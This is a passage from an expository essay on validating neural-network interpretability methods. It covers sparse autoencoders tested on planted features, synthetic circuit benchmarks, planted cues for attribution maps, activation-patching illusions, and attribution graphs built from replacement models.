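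Tigges and colleagues tested the claim about sparsity in one model, where keeping about 8% of the neurons in the parts of the network selected for each token raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), an outside test of the claim, allowed the same rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest model has so many more neurons that it needed about twenty times as many for each token. Needing more neurons makes an explanation of a whole computation much longer, but it does not contradict the finding that individual neurons are readable.

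Other researchers are more doubtful. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. It also cites Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. That could be true even if nearly every neuron is readable, because someone could read the individual neurons without understanding what the network does with them.

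Neurons and SAE latents are partly independent ways to study a network. A neuron exists before anyone trains an SAE, so the SAE's loss cannot have shaped it. Software copies activations exactly and, unlike a fixative, adds nothing to them, so reading the same activations is not a problem by itself. Shared errors are more likely to come from the text researchers feed in and the language models that write the labels. A probe and an SAE also both assume that a concept corresponds to a direction. If the network stores something in a more complicated way, both may miss it or replace it with something simpler.

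Even a perfect match between a neuron and a latent could come from the text. Suppose a passage of 1,000 tokens contains the word "Stark" ten times, and a neuron and a separately trained latent are both active on exactly those ten tokens. If each had picked ten tokens at random, the chance of a match would be less than one in 10²³, far smaller than in the platelet example. But Heap and colleagues found a latent for "Stark" in a network with random weights, and a neuron in such a network might also be active on the word. The match rules out coincidence and makes an artifact of the SAE unlikely, but it isn't evidence that the network learned anything. To get that evidence, the researcher would have to repeat the comparison on a randomized copy of the network and find that the match disappears.

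## Tests on networks and data whose structure is known

Two methods that share an error will agree, so comparing them will not reveal it. A specimen made to a known design can expose the error, because a microscopist can compare the image with the design.

Hacking's example in *Microscopes* is the metal grid that Skaer used to find his platelets again. The maker draws a large grid in pen and ink with a letter in the corner of each square, shrinks it photographically, and deposits metal on the result. The finished disc is barely visible to the naked eye, but a dozen kinds of microscope, many using unrelated physical processes, show the original squares and letters. Hacking trusts the image because "we made the grid to be just that way". Anyone who doubted it would have to believe that the shrinking had gone wrong and that every microscope happened to show the original letters anyway.

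The grid is good evidence that these microscopes can image lines and letters of that size in metal, but it doesn't test fixatives, because metal doesn't need fixing. A specimen whose structure is known tests only the steps it goes through, and only on its own kind of material. Interpretability researchers have made such specimens from artificial activations, small networks and altered photographs, which have the same limits.

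### Planted directions

Besides their frozen-component experiments, Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations. They drew 3,200 random directions fᵢ in a space of 100 dimensions and built each activation vector as

x = Σ bᵢcᵢfᵢ

where bᵢ is 1 if direction i is active and 0 if it is not, and cᵢ is its strength, usually fairly close to 1. About 20 directions were active in each vector. The SAEs had 3,200 latents with a target of 20 active at a time, so they had the right size and the right sparsity from the start.

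The researchers scored reconstruction by explained variance:

explained variance = 1 − E‖x − x̂‖² / E‖x − E[x]‖²

Here E is an average over the data and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction. The score is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than always guessing the average vector. To find out whether the SAE had learned the planted directions, they compared each one with every decoder direction dⱼ and kept the highest cosine similarity:

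recovery(fᵢ) = maxⱼ (fᵢ · dⱼ) / (‖fᵢ‖ ‖dⱼ‖)

A similarity of 0.8 is a lenient standard, since it allows an angle of 37 degrees between the two directions. But it is well above chance, because the closest of 3,200 random directions would typically reach only about 0.35.

In the first version of the data, every direction was active equally often, on one vector in 160. The TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of latents on every input, recovered 99.9% of the planted directions. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch, found three of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. These three designs still explained about two-thirds of the variance, which researchers would normally consider fairly good. They could do this with wrong directions because there are more than 10⁵¹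 ways to choose 20 latents from 3,200, and in only 100 dimensions some wrong combination will often add up to nearly the right vector.

In the second version, the frequencies had a long tail. The most common directions were active on about one vector in 16 and the rarest on one in 300,000. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. These results are better than the percentages suggest, because the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of all activity, and the most common 43% for about 99%. An SAE gains very little by giving a latent to a direction that is almost never active. But rarity does not explain why some SAEs failed when the frequencies were equal, and explained variance did not show how many directions an SAE had found in either version.

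### How much the settings matter

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. That may be part of the reason, but TopK fails on other artificial data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) planted between 3,072 and 12,288 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 60 active at a time. They matched each planted direction to one latent and averaged the similarities. The table gives TopK's results when all directions were equally frequent.

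| Planted directions | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.18 |

The last figure is hardly better than chance, since the closest of 12,288 random directions would typically reach about 0.14.

Choi and colleagues used a different method to recover nearly all the planted directions in all 16 combinations of dictionary size and frequency. The data therefore contained enough information to recover them, and the SAEs had failed to extract it. An ordinary SAE encoder computes all the latent values in one step. The other method holds the dictionary fixed and searches, for each activation vector separately, for the values that minimize the usual sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. It then re-estimates the nonzero values without the penalty, which removes the shrinkage, and only then adjusts the dictionary. A further term discourages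 near-duplicate latents.

On activations from real models, the method's dictionaries had a similarity of 0.84 across random seeds, which was higher than for the average SAE but lower than on artificial data. Choi and colleagues suggest that real activations may contain more concepts, with more uneven frequencies, or may not be sparse sums of directions at all. They also say it is unclear which of their 16 settings is most realistic.

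In their artificial data, SAEs that agreed more closely across seeds also recovered more of the true structure, with a correlation of 0.90 for directions. This is consistent with the earlier warning that stable latents can be wrong, because that warning concerned correlated concepts. The planted directions were active independently of each other, so nothing in the data would lead SAEs to learn the same mixture of them from every seed.

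Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a more complete failure. None of 200 SAEs recovered all 256 features planted in 64 dimensions, and 156 did not recover even one to a similarity of 0.95, although reconstruction was nearly perfect. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median similarity only from 0.727 to 0.729. The SAEs probably failed because they were hardly sparse. On average, they had between 75 and 123 active latents when only four to eight planted features were active. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct almost anything without finding the right directions. Plascencia used the original design, which penalizes activity, so the result is weak evidence about designs that cap it.

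Such experiments differ in their data, SAE designs and rules for matching directions, so their recovery figures are not estimates of one underlying rate. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point.

### Correlated and nested features

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) describes an attempt to make artificial activations more like those of a language model. The researchers planted 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and arranged 10,880 of them in 128 trees. A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is, and features with the same parent exclude each other, as "dog" and "bird" do under "animal". The features also have weak correlations and very uneven frequencies, and about 34 are active at a time. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because the researchers assume that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has concepts.

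The best design, Matryoshka, reached an average F1 score of about 0.88 when each latent was used to detect its closest planted feature. Linear classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most frequent features. SAEs are trained without labels, which gave the classifiers an advantage, but the classifiers' success shows that the information is easy to read from the activations.

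Reconstruction was again a poor guide to how well a design detected the planted features. The matching pursuit design selects latents one at a time, each time taking the one that best fits what remains of the vector. It had the best reconstruction of the five designs but was poor at detecting the planted features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the features overlapped more, its explained variance rose while its detection got worse. They conclude that it exploits the overlaps to improve reconstruction, and that more elaborate encoders may easily overfit in this way. Choi and colleagues' method is also more elaborate than an ordinary encoder, yet it recovered its planted directions, so elaborate encoding can't be the whole explanation. But their data had no trees or correlations, which may have made the task easier.

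Researchers can also use planted features to check the scores used to judge SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and compared their scores on artificial versions of standard tests with how well they had recovered the features. One test takes a probe trained on biased data, such as data in which every doctor is male, removes the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much of the bias disappears. When the test removed many latents, SAEs that had recovered the planted features better tended to score worse. On Gemma-2-2B, when the test removed 500 latents, the score fell as SAEs were trained for longer. Chanin advises against using this score. He could not check the interpretability scores that language models give, because planted features have no meaning to describe.

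### Networks with a built-in mechanism

Artificial activations contain no computation, so they can't test methods that trace how a network reaches its output. To test those methods, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, makes such networks by compiling short programs into the weights of a transformer, the architecture used in language models. The program determines the weights, much as the drawing determines the tiny grid.

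Compiled networks look very different from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they have no superposition, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. A method might do well on them only because they contain so little besides the compiled program. Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new networks to carry out the same programs. At each training step, they ran the compiled network on one input but replaced one internal value with the value it would have on another input. They then trained the new network to give the same output when its corresponding part was replaced in the same way.

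Parts of the new network that correspond to nothing in the program may still influence the output, so a second rule requires that replacing their activations leave the output unchanged. Without this rule, those parts often had large effects. The collection has 86 networks, of which 85 carry out compiled programs. The other carries out a simplified version of a mechanism that researchers had proposed for how GPT-2 works out who receives something in a sentence.

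Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the networks to compare five methods for finding the parts and connections that carry out a task. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat Subnetwork Probing, which uses gradients to learn which parts to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). A randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. An earlier comparison, which relied largely on mechanisms that people had worked out by hand, had not shown which of the two was better.

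But the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the researchers had trained them until every replacement gave the right output. That would handicap methods that rely on gradients, so part of ACDC's lead may be a preparation artifact, caused by how the researchers made the networks. One gradient method, which averages over several points, did about as well as ACDC. Parts of the networks outside the built-in mechanisms also affected the output when the researchers set activations to zero, though not when they replaced activations with their averages. Many researchers consider zeroing unreliable, but Gupta and colleagues allow that the networks may not work entirely by the built-in mechanisms.

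Later work has extended the collection without removing its main limitation. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) adds networks so that a method can learn from some known mechanisms how to locate others, and sets aside 16 cases for testing. It reports that there is no established way to obtain a unique or provably correct mechanism for a real-world transformer. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes concerns that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained ones. It also mentions MIB, a 2025 benchmark that includes both kinds, but the reference answers for the naturally trained networks come from earlier interpretability work, so they are not known in the way a compiled program is.

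### Planted cues for attribution maps

Researchers can test attribution maps by planting a cue in the images and checking whether the maps highlight it, but they must also make sure that the network uses the cue. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the correct label from those that influence the network's prediction, and a faithful map should show the second kind. The early benchmark in Yang's *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) did not fully ensure that the network used the planted cue. Critics later objected that a network trained to classify backgrounds could ignore the planted foreground object, even if the object also predicted the label.

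In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels at random, so that the birds' appearance no longer predicted the label. They then altered every image that had one of the two labels, for instance by adding a watermark. A network that ignored the watermark would be right half the time on average, and its chance of reaching 95% on 200 test images would be less than one in 10⁴³. Of the 100 networks they trained, 70 passed 95%, and they used only those.

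The score was the share of a map's total attribution that fell inside the altered region. A correct map should score close to 100%, while a random map would score the region's share of the image area. None of the five methods was consistently near 100%. The best was SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the image contributes when combined with different selections of the other parts. It averaged 69% when the altered region covered 40% of the image, about halfway from chance to a perfect score. Maps were also better at showing that a watermark was present than at showing that its absence had decided the answer.

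Zhou and colleagues ran a similar test on attention weights, which some researchers read as a measure of how important each word is. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks reached 97% accuracy, which they could do only by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention on average.

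A map can also highlight a cue that the network does not use. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested for this by training pairs of networks. In one task, they put a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. One network learned to rely on the tag. Adding the tag to other X-rays changed that network's answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85% of the time, compared with less than 10% for the other network. The researchers then gave both networks images with the tag and compared the resulting maps with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. The similarity measure is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

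| Images | Method | Network relies on tag | Network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knee X-rays | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

In the dog photographs, gradient maps highlighted the tag slightly more strongly when the network did not use it. Guided backpropagation had the highest score whether or not the network used the tag. This fits the method's derivation, because guided maps tend to reproduce sharp edges, and a printed tag has many. If the researchers had tested only networks that rely on the tag, guided backpropagation would have looked like the best method.

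All the methods struggled when the planted cue was a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network for use. Participants who had not been told about possible cues did not reliably reject the faulty networks, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Among those who had been told, only the users of TCAV, which tests a concept the user specifies, rejected the faulty networks. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues.

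Recent tests plant cues that are harder to find. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places shapes, some of them very small, on crowded pictures from the *Where's Waldo?* books, to challenge maps that show only coarse blobs. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026) uses images whose left half determines a direction and whose right half is irrelevant. The network outputs several numbers, and one way to draw a map is to take the gradient of their sum. If the outputs are cos θ and sin θ, the sum changes at the rate cos θ − sin θ, which is zero at 45 degrees, so the map loses its signal there even if the network computes θ perfectly. In a version with four outputs, maps of the sum scored 0.495 near such points, about chance level, while maps that follow the direction itself stayed near 1. Only 52 of the 2,000 images were near these points, so an average over all the images would barely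 have revealed the fault.

### Transfer to ordinary networks

Planted dictionaries favour SAEs because the data are built as sparse sums of directions, as SAEs assume. Some concepts in language models seem to lie on a circle instead, and an SAE that recovers every planted direction might still split the circle into separate latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore treat their benchmark as a lower bound, because a design that fails on data that fit its main assumption is unlikely to work on data that may not. Gupta and colleagues make a similar argument about small networks that each perform one simple task.

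A failure on an easy test is more informative than a success because even a poor method may pass. Suppose a sound method passes 95% of the time, an unsound one passes 50% of the time, and the method being tested is initially as likely to be sound as unsound. A pass then raises the odds that it is sound from 1 to 1 to only 1.9 to 1, while a failure lowers them to 1 to 10.

This reasoning depends on the test being easier than the real task, which isn't always true. In the 100-dimensional data, each planted direction typically has a neighbour with a similarity of about 0.35. In SynthSAEBench the similarity is about 0.15, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate is what a billion features would produce in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The 100-dimensional data may therefore be harder than a real model in this respect. The three designs that failed on equal frequencies still did poorly, because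 TopK recovered nearly everything from the same data. No design came close to that on the long-tailed data, so the low recovery there is weaker evidence against any one of them.

SynthSAEBench reproduces several patterns seen in real language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs have good latents despite poor reconstruction, and supervised probes beat SAEs. This gives some reason to expect that a ranking of SAE designs will carry over to real models. There is much less reason to expect that a recovery rate will, since nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they are correlated.

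The planted-cue results transfer more directly, because most of the networks were standard image classifiers trained in the usual way on real photographs or X-rays, and only the cue was artificial. A method that misses a planted watermark could well miss one in a hospital's data, and even a method that finds it may miss a subtler cue. Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing any network that matters, which involves training a similar network that has to use a known feature and checking that the method highlights it. *AttributionLab* (2023) also proposes testing methods before deployment, in fully synthetic settings that it acknowledges may appear primitive. A dry run should include a second network that ignores the feature, to check that the method does not highlight it there. The gradient maps of the dog photographs would have passed the first check and failed the second.

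## Tests by intervention inside the network

A dry run checks a method on a network prepared for the purpose. To check a particular finding in the network they care about, researchers can alter the structure they think they have found and see whether the output changes. Hacking gives similar advice about cells in *Microscopes*, where he tells readers to interfere as well as look, for example by injecting fluid into one part of a cell. The microscopist watches a handmade glass needle go through the cell wall, then turns a screw on a plunger outside and sees fluid leave the needle's tip. If the fluid arrives in the part of the cell that the image showed, it is harder to believe that the part is an artifact of the optics.

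Hacking also describes bursting the cell wall and having to start again with another specimen. That failure is easy to see, but when an intervention disrupts a network's computation, the output can still look exactly as the researcher hoped.

### Removing or replacing a direction

Suppose a probe reads the tense of a sentence from the activations h along a direction v of length one. The value it reads is v·h. A researcher can remove that value by computing

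h′ = h − (v·h)v

or replace it with the value from another input. If the network is processing input B and the new value comes from input A, the activations become

h′ = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B)v

Everything at right angles to v stays the same. The replacement is a form of activation patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a network into another. For example, they might run a language model on "The Colosseum is in" but copy in one component's activations from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", that component probably matters for recalling where landmarks are.

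Almost any change to the activations can make a network slightly worse, so researchers need a control direction. If removing v lowers accuracy from 90% to 78%, and removing an unrelated direction lowers it to 79%, the network may not have been using tense at all. A random direction may be too weak a control. In a layer with 2,304 activations, it typically accounts for about 1/2,304 of an activation vector's squared length. If v accounts for much more, removing the random direction would do less harm simply because it removes less. A fairer control is a direction unrelated to tense along which the activations vary about as much as they do along v.

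Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues published in 2021, includes a similar control. The method removes directions from a language model's representations one after another until no linear probe can detect a given property. The researchers measured how much this worsened the model's predictions and compared that with the effect of removing the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model depended on the property.

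### Properties that are readable but unused

Ravichander and colleagues, also in 2021, trained networks on data in which a property such as tense could not help with the task, and found that probes could often detect the property anyway. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) cites similar evidence about single neurons from Jing Huang and others, who found in 2023 that neurons in GPT-2 XL whose activity closely followed a concept could have little or no effect on tasks involving that concept.

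Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use a toy network that shows how this can happen. It takes a number x, computes the three activations (x, 0, x), and outputs

0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

which equals x. A probe can read x perfectly from h₁, but the output gives h₁ a weight of zero. The information is there and the network never uses it.

The MLP layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, contain many directions like h₁. Each layer computes 3,072 activations, which a matrix then reduces to the 768 numbers that the layer passes on. This discards at least 2,304 dimensions, so variation along those dimensions cannot affect the output.

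Makelov and colleagues found a readable property in those dimensions. They gave GPT-2 sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which it should complete with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model does this partly by tracking whether the repeated name came first or second. In one MLP layer, a direction within the discarded dimensions separated the two word orders well. Patching along it did not change the model's preference between the names, a result that is mathematically guaranteed.

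Intervention alone could make it seem that the network uses a property that only the probe computes. Suppose a layer stores two yes-or-no facts along separate directions, and a multilayer probe learns to report whether exactly one of them is true. The network may never compute that combination, but changing it requires flipping one of the facts, and the output may well respond to that fact. A control task is a better test in such cases.

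A lack of effect does not prove that a property is unused either. The network may also store it elsewhere, or components that are normally inactive may take over when the activations change. Researchers have observed such backup behaviour in language models. Removing directions also leaves behind any version of the property that a linear probe can't read.

### The subspace patching illusion

Patching can also make an unused direction look used. Suppose a researcher runs the toy network on x = 1 and patches in values from a run with x = 5.

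| Direction patched | Activations afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₁ | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₂ | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h₃ | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of h₁ and h₂ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Patching h₃ changes the output to 5 because the network carries x there. Patching the mixture has the same effect, although patching h₁ or h₂ alone has none. The mixture works because h₁ differs between the two inputs and h₂ is connected to the output. On ordinary inputs h₂ is always zero, and Makelov and colleagues call such a direction dormant. The patch gives h₂ a value that no input would. A researcher who saw only the outputs might conclude that the network stores x along the mixture.

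Researchers are unlikely to choose such a mixture by hand, but they often search for directions automatically. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. This goal does not favour directions the network ordinarily uses over others that produce the same change.

Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for where GPT-2 Small encodes the order of the names. They searched the MLP layer and the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its result. They scored each patch by the percentage by which it reduced the model's log-odds in favour of the right name. At 100%, the log-odds favour neither name on average, and above 100% they favour the wrong one on average.

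| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All the activations | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by DAS | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that later steps read | 14% | 128% |
| Only the part of it that they ignore | 0% | 14% |

In the residual stream, the effect hardly depends on the ignored part. "Ignored" here means ignored by the three attention heads that mainly use this signal, because some later component reads every part of the residual stream. In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears without the ignored part, even though that part has no effect alone. Patching the whole layer does not produce the effect either, which suggests that the layer normally contributes nothing to this signal.

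An independent method supports the residual-stream result. Makelov and colleagues calculated the direction that most strongly shifts the attention of those three heads from one name to the other, without training anything to change the output. This direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the one DAS found, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Makelov and colleagues also made a blank control for the MLP layer. They ran a copy of the layer with random weights, trained a new direction in it, patched along that direction, and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The effect was even larger than before. The misleading direction therefore depends less on what the layer has learned than on the layer's position between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it. They expect most MLP layers in such a position to contain a misleading direction.

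The direction is therefore a method artifact, comparable to the membrane folds that slow fixation produces, if a researcher takes it as evidence that the MLP layer represents the order of the names.

The same mechanism may explain an earlier finding that editing a fact in a language model can succeed even in layers where the fact does not seem to be stored. Such an edit slightly changes the weights of one MLP layer, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues showed that, over a wide range of layers in GPT-2 XL, this kind of edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction that relies on the discarded dimensions. The edit can succeed by activating a dormant path, so its success does not show where the model stored the fact.

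### The dispute over the illusion

Wu and colleagues, some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They think these directions reflect how the network responds, and that a good method should find them. They also argue that the test for illusions rejects directions that everyone considers faithful. The toy output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), and the part of h₃ along that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch along that part, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test h₃ itself seems to be an illusion.

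This result depends on how the patch treats length. The vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of about 0.45. If a researcher first rescales it to length one, as Makelov and colleagues' definition of a patch requires, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. (Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make h₃ look worse, but the arithmetic shows that it makes h₃ look better.) After rescaling, however, the misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes. The toy output depends on only one direction, so any patch along that direction replaces the whole output, and the network is too small to show whether the test works.

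The two groups agree on the main measurements in GPT-2 but disagree about what counts as an effect. The patch in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% or more in the residual stream. Wu and colleagues argue that 4% amounts to finding nothing, so there was no false result to explain. They point out that log-odds can halve without changing any answer, for instance when the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

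Makelov and colleagues chose log-odds because several components share the signal, so any one of them may not be able to change the answer alone. On a typical sentence, the model favours the right name by about 33 to 1, and a 47% reduction in the log-odds brings this to about 6 to 1. That is a substantial change for one direction in one layer, but the toy illusion is stronger because it changes the output completely.

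Makelov and colleagues did find patches with strong effects on factual recall, where changing a single direction often changed the answer. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way may only make the model return one memorized answer, and would probably not work for other facts. This criticism is fair. The experiment with names is better designed, because Makelov and colleagues tested those directions on new names and sentence templates, but the effect is weaker.

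The groups also disagree about whether a direction can be false. An MLP layer might contain two real signals that always cancel out, and patching one would stop them from cancelling. Makelov and colleagues can't rule this out for any given layer, but they think it unlikely to be true of every layer between two communicating components. The random-weights control supports them, since random weights are very unlikely to have learned such a pair of signals. Wu and colleagues are still right that the direction shows something true about how the network would respond to activations that don't normally occur in it.

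### Activations that no input produces

Many kinds of intervention produce activations that the network would not normally have. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric reason. Suppose all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1 centered on the origin, and two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other can give (1, 1), which lies outside the circle because its length is about 1.41. The paper examines three common techniques, including DAS and replacing activations with an SAE's reconstruction, and finds that all three move activations away from their natural distribution.

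The conclusion may still be sound if later layers ignore the change or respond to it as they would to a natural activation. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it activates hidden pathways or changes behaviour without the researcher noticing. Whether a departure is harmful also depends on the claim. An unnatural activation may be enough to show that a layer can influence the answer, but not to show how the layer normally does so.

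To find out whether researchers can detect the harmful cases, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with between 124 million and 7 billion parameters. Compiled networks have a known mechanism throughout, whereas these were ordinary trained models with a small known addition. Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u·x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a chosen direction, and b is slightly higher than the largest value of u·x on any test sentence. If the largest value is 4.0 and b is 4.3, the unit stays at zero on every sentence. If an intervention raises u·x to 6, the unit becomes active at 1.7 and pushes the model towards an answer. Liu and Chen could then switch the planted units off and see whether a successful intervention still succeeded.

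The experiments consisted of about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and matching a verb to its subject. On the pronoun task, the distance between the altered activations and the nearest natural ones performed worse than chance as a warning sign in every model, with an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46. Interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to stay closer to natural activations than those that succeeded properly.

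In their own test, Liu and Chen look at later layers instead. They repeat the intervention while holding each later neuron within the range it has on ordinary sentences with the same answer, and measure how much of the effect disappears. When the planted pathways pushed neurons outside their usual ranges, this test reached an AUROC between 0.82 and 1.00, partly because it is designed to detect such activity. When Liu and Chen spread a pathway over 128 neurons and kept each within its usual range, the AUROC fell to between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. A more elaborate version of the test helped in some of these cases, but no version was reliable in all of them.

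On the pronoun task, when DAS trained on a model whose planted pathways pushed neurons out of range, between 81% and 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. In GPT-2, adding a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced the share from nearly all to under 5%. These figures show that DAS will use a strong hidden pathway if there is one, but not how many such pathways ordinary models have.

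In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range activity. This is consistent with Makelov and colleagues, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream, which Makelov and colleagues had recommended as the safer place. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, about 30% of DAS's successes at the final word of the verb task depended on out-of-range activity. Liu and Chen had barred DAS from the direction that carried the real signal and from the main directions of variation, so any success had to come from elsewhere. They treat the successes that depended on out-of-range activity as candidates for a natural hidden pathway. The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia are reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of range, since the test often misses other pathways.

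### Mechanisms read from a replacement model

Anthropic's 2025 attribution graphs go further than patching, because researchers read the mechanism from a substitute for the network. Ameisen and colleagues built this substitute, called the replacement model, by replacing the network's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder. The transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input instead of reconstructing the activations it receives, and each of its latents can contribute to the output of every later MLP layer.

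Studying a transcoder in place of a model's MLP layers is like studying a freeze-fracture replica, since the microscopist cleans away the cell and examines the metal. But the metal copies the shape of the broken surface directly, whereas the transcoder is only trained to match the MLP layers' outputs.

The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million latents, about 88 of them active per token. The replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model half the time. Ameisen and colleagues tested it only on tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text.

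To study a particular prompt, researchers correct the replacement model by adding an error term wherever its output differs from the original's. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The corrected model matches the original exactly on that prompt, but only because the error terms supply whatever was missing. Suppose an MLP layer outputs 10 and the transcoder gives 8, so the error term is 2. If a researcher then suppresses an earlier latent, the real output might fall to 9 and the transcoder's to 4. The error term stays at 2, so the corrected model gives 6 where the original gives 9. A perfect match before the change is therefore no evidence that the two models would respond to it in the same way.

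The graph has a node for each active latent, each word of the prompt, each error term and each likely output. A connection's strength is the activation of the earlier latent multiplied by a weight. For a prompt asking which sport Michael Jordan plays, one path runs from "Michael Jordan" through latents about basketball to the answer, and another from "plays" and "sport" through latents that promote sports in general. Error terms have no incoming connections, so a path traced back from the output stops when it reaches one. In one graph, about 61% of the influence on the output led back to words in the prompt, and the rest began at error terms. In another, for a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error terms.

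Ameisen and colleagues check a graph by changing latents in the original model. They usually set a group of latents to the negative of their normal values, then see whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. When they suppressed Claude 3.5 Haiku's latents for the final 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95. This looks like the original tens digit combined with the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

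These experiments are a weaker test than they seem. If the graph contains a direct connection from latent A to latent B, suppressing A will reduce B almost automatically, because the connection consists of fixed weights and the researchers also hold the attention patterns fixed. The informative result is whether the change in B then affects latent C and the output as predicted. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this. They also typically chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect, and often had to change latents by more than their natural range to change the answer. According to Grant and colleagues, some experiments of this kind multiply a latent's value by as much as 15. Changes that large could easily activate a hidden pathway, and the output would then seem to confirm the graph when that pathway had actually produced it.

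Ameisen and colleagues also made broader measurements, which do not depend on choosing a good example. On 20 prompts, they switched off every latent in the graph and compared the effect on later latents with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a fairly good guide to which latents affect which others. It predicts exact changes less well. They made the same alteration in the original model and its corrected replacement, then compared the changes one layer later. The cosine similarity was about 0.8. Even with ideal scaling, a prediction with that similarity leaves 36% of the squared change unexplained (1 − 0.8²), and the measured error was about 40%. The disagreement grew considerably over further layers, so short steps in a graph have better support than long chains of them.

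The design of the transcoder also shapes the graph. For a prompt asking which country has Copenhagen as its capital, per-layer transcoders produced a graph with a path through seven latents that all represented Copenhagen. A cross-layer transcoder replaced them with latents in the first layer. The resulting graph is easier to read but omits a chain in which latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforce each other. If the original model contains that chain, the simpler graph is wrong about the mechanism even though it gives the right answer.

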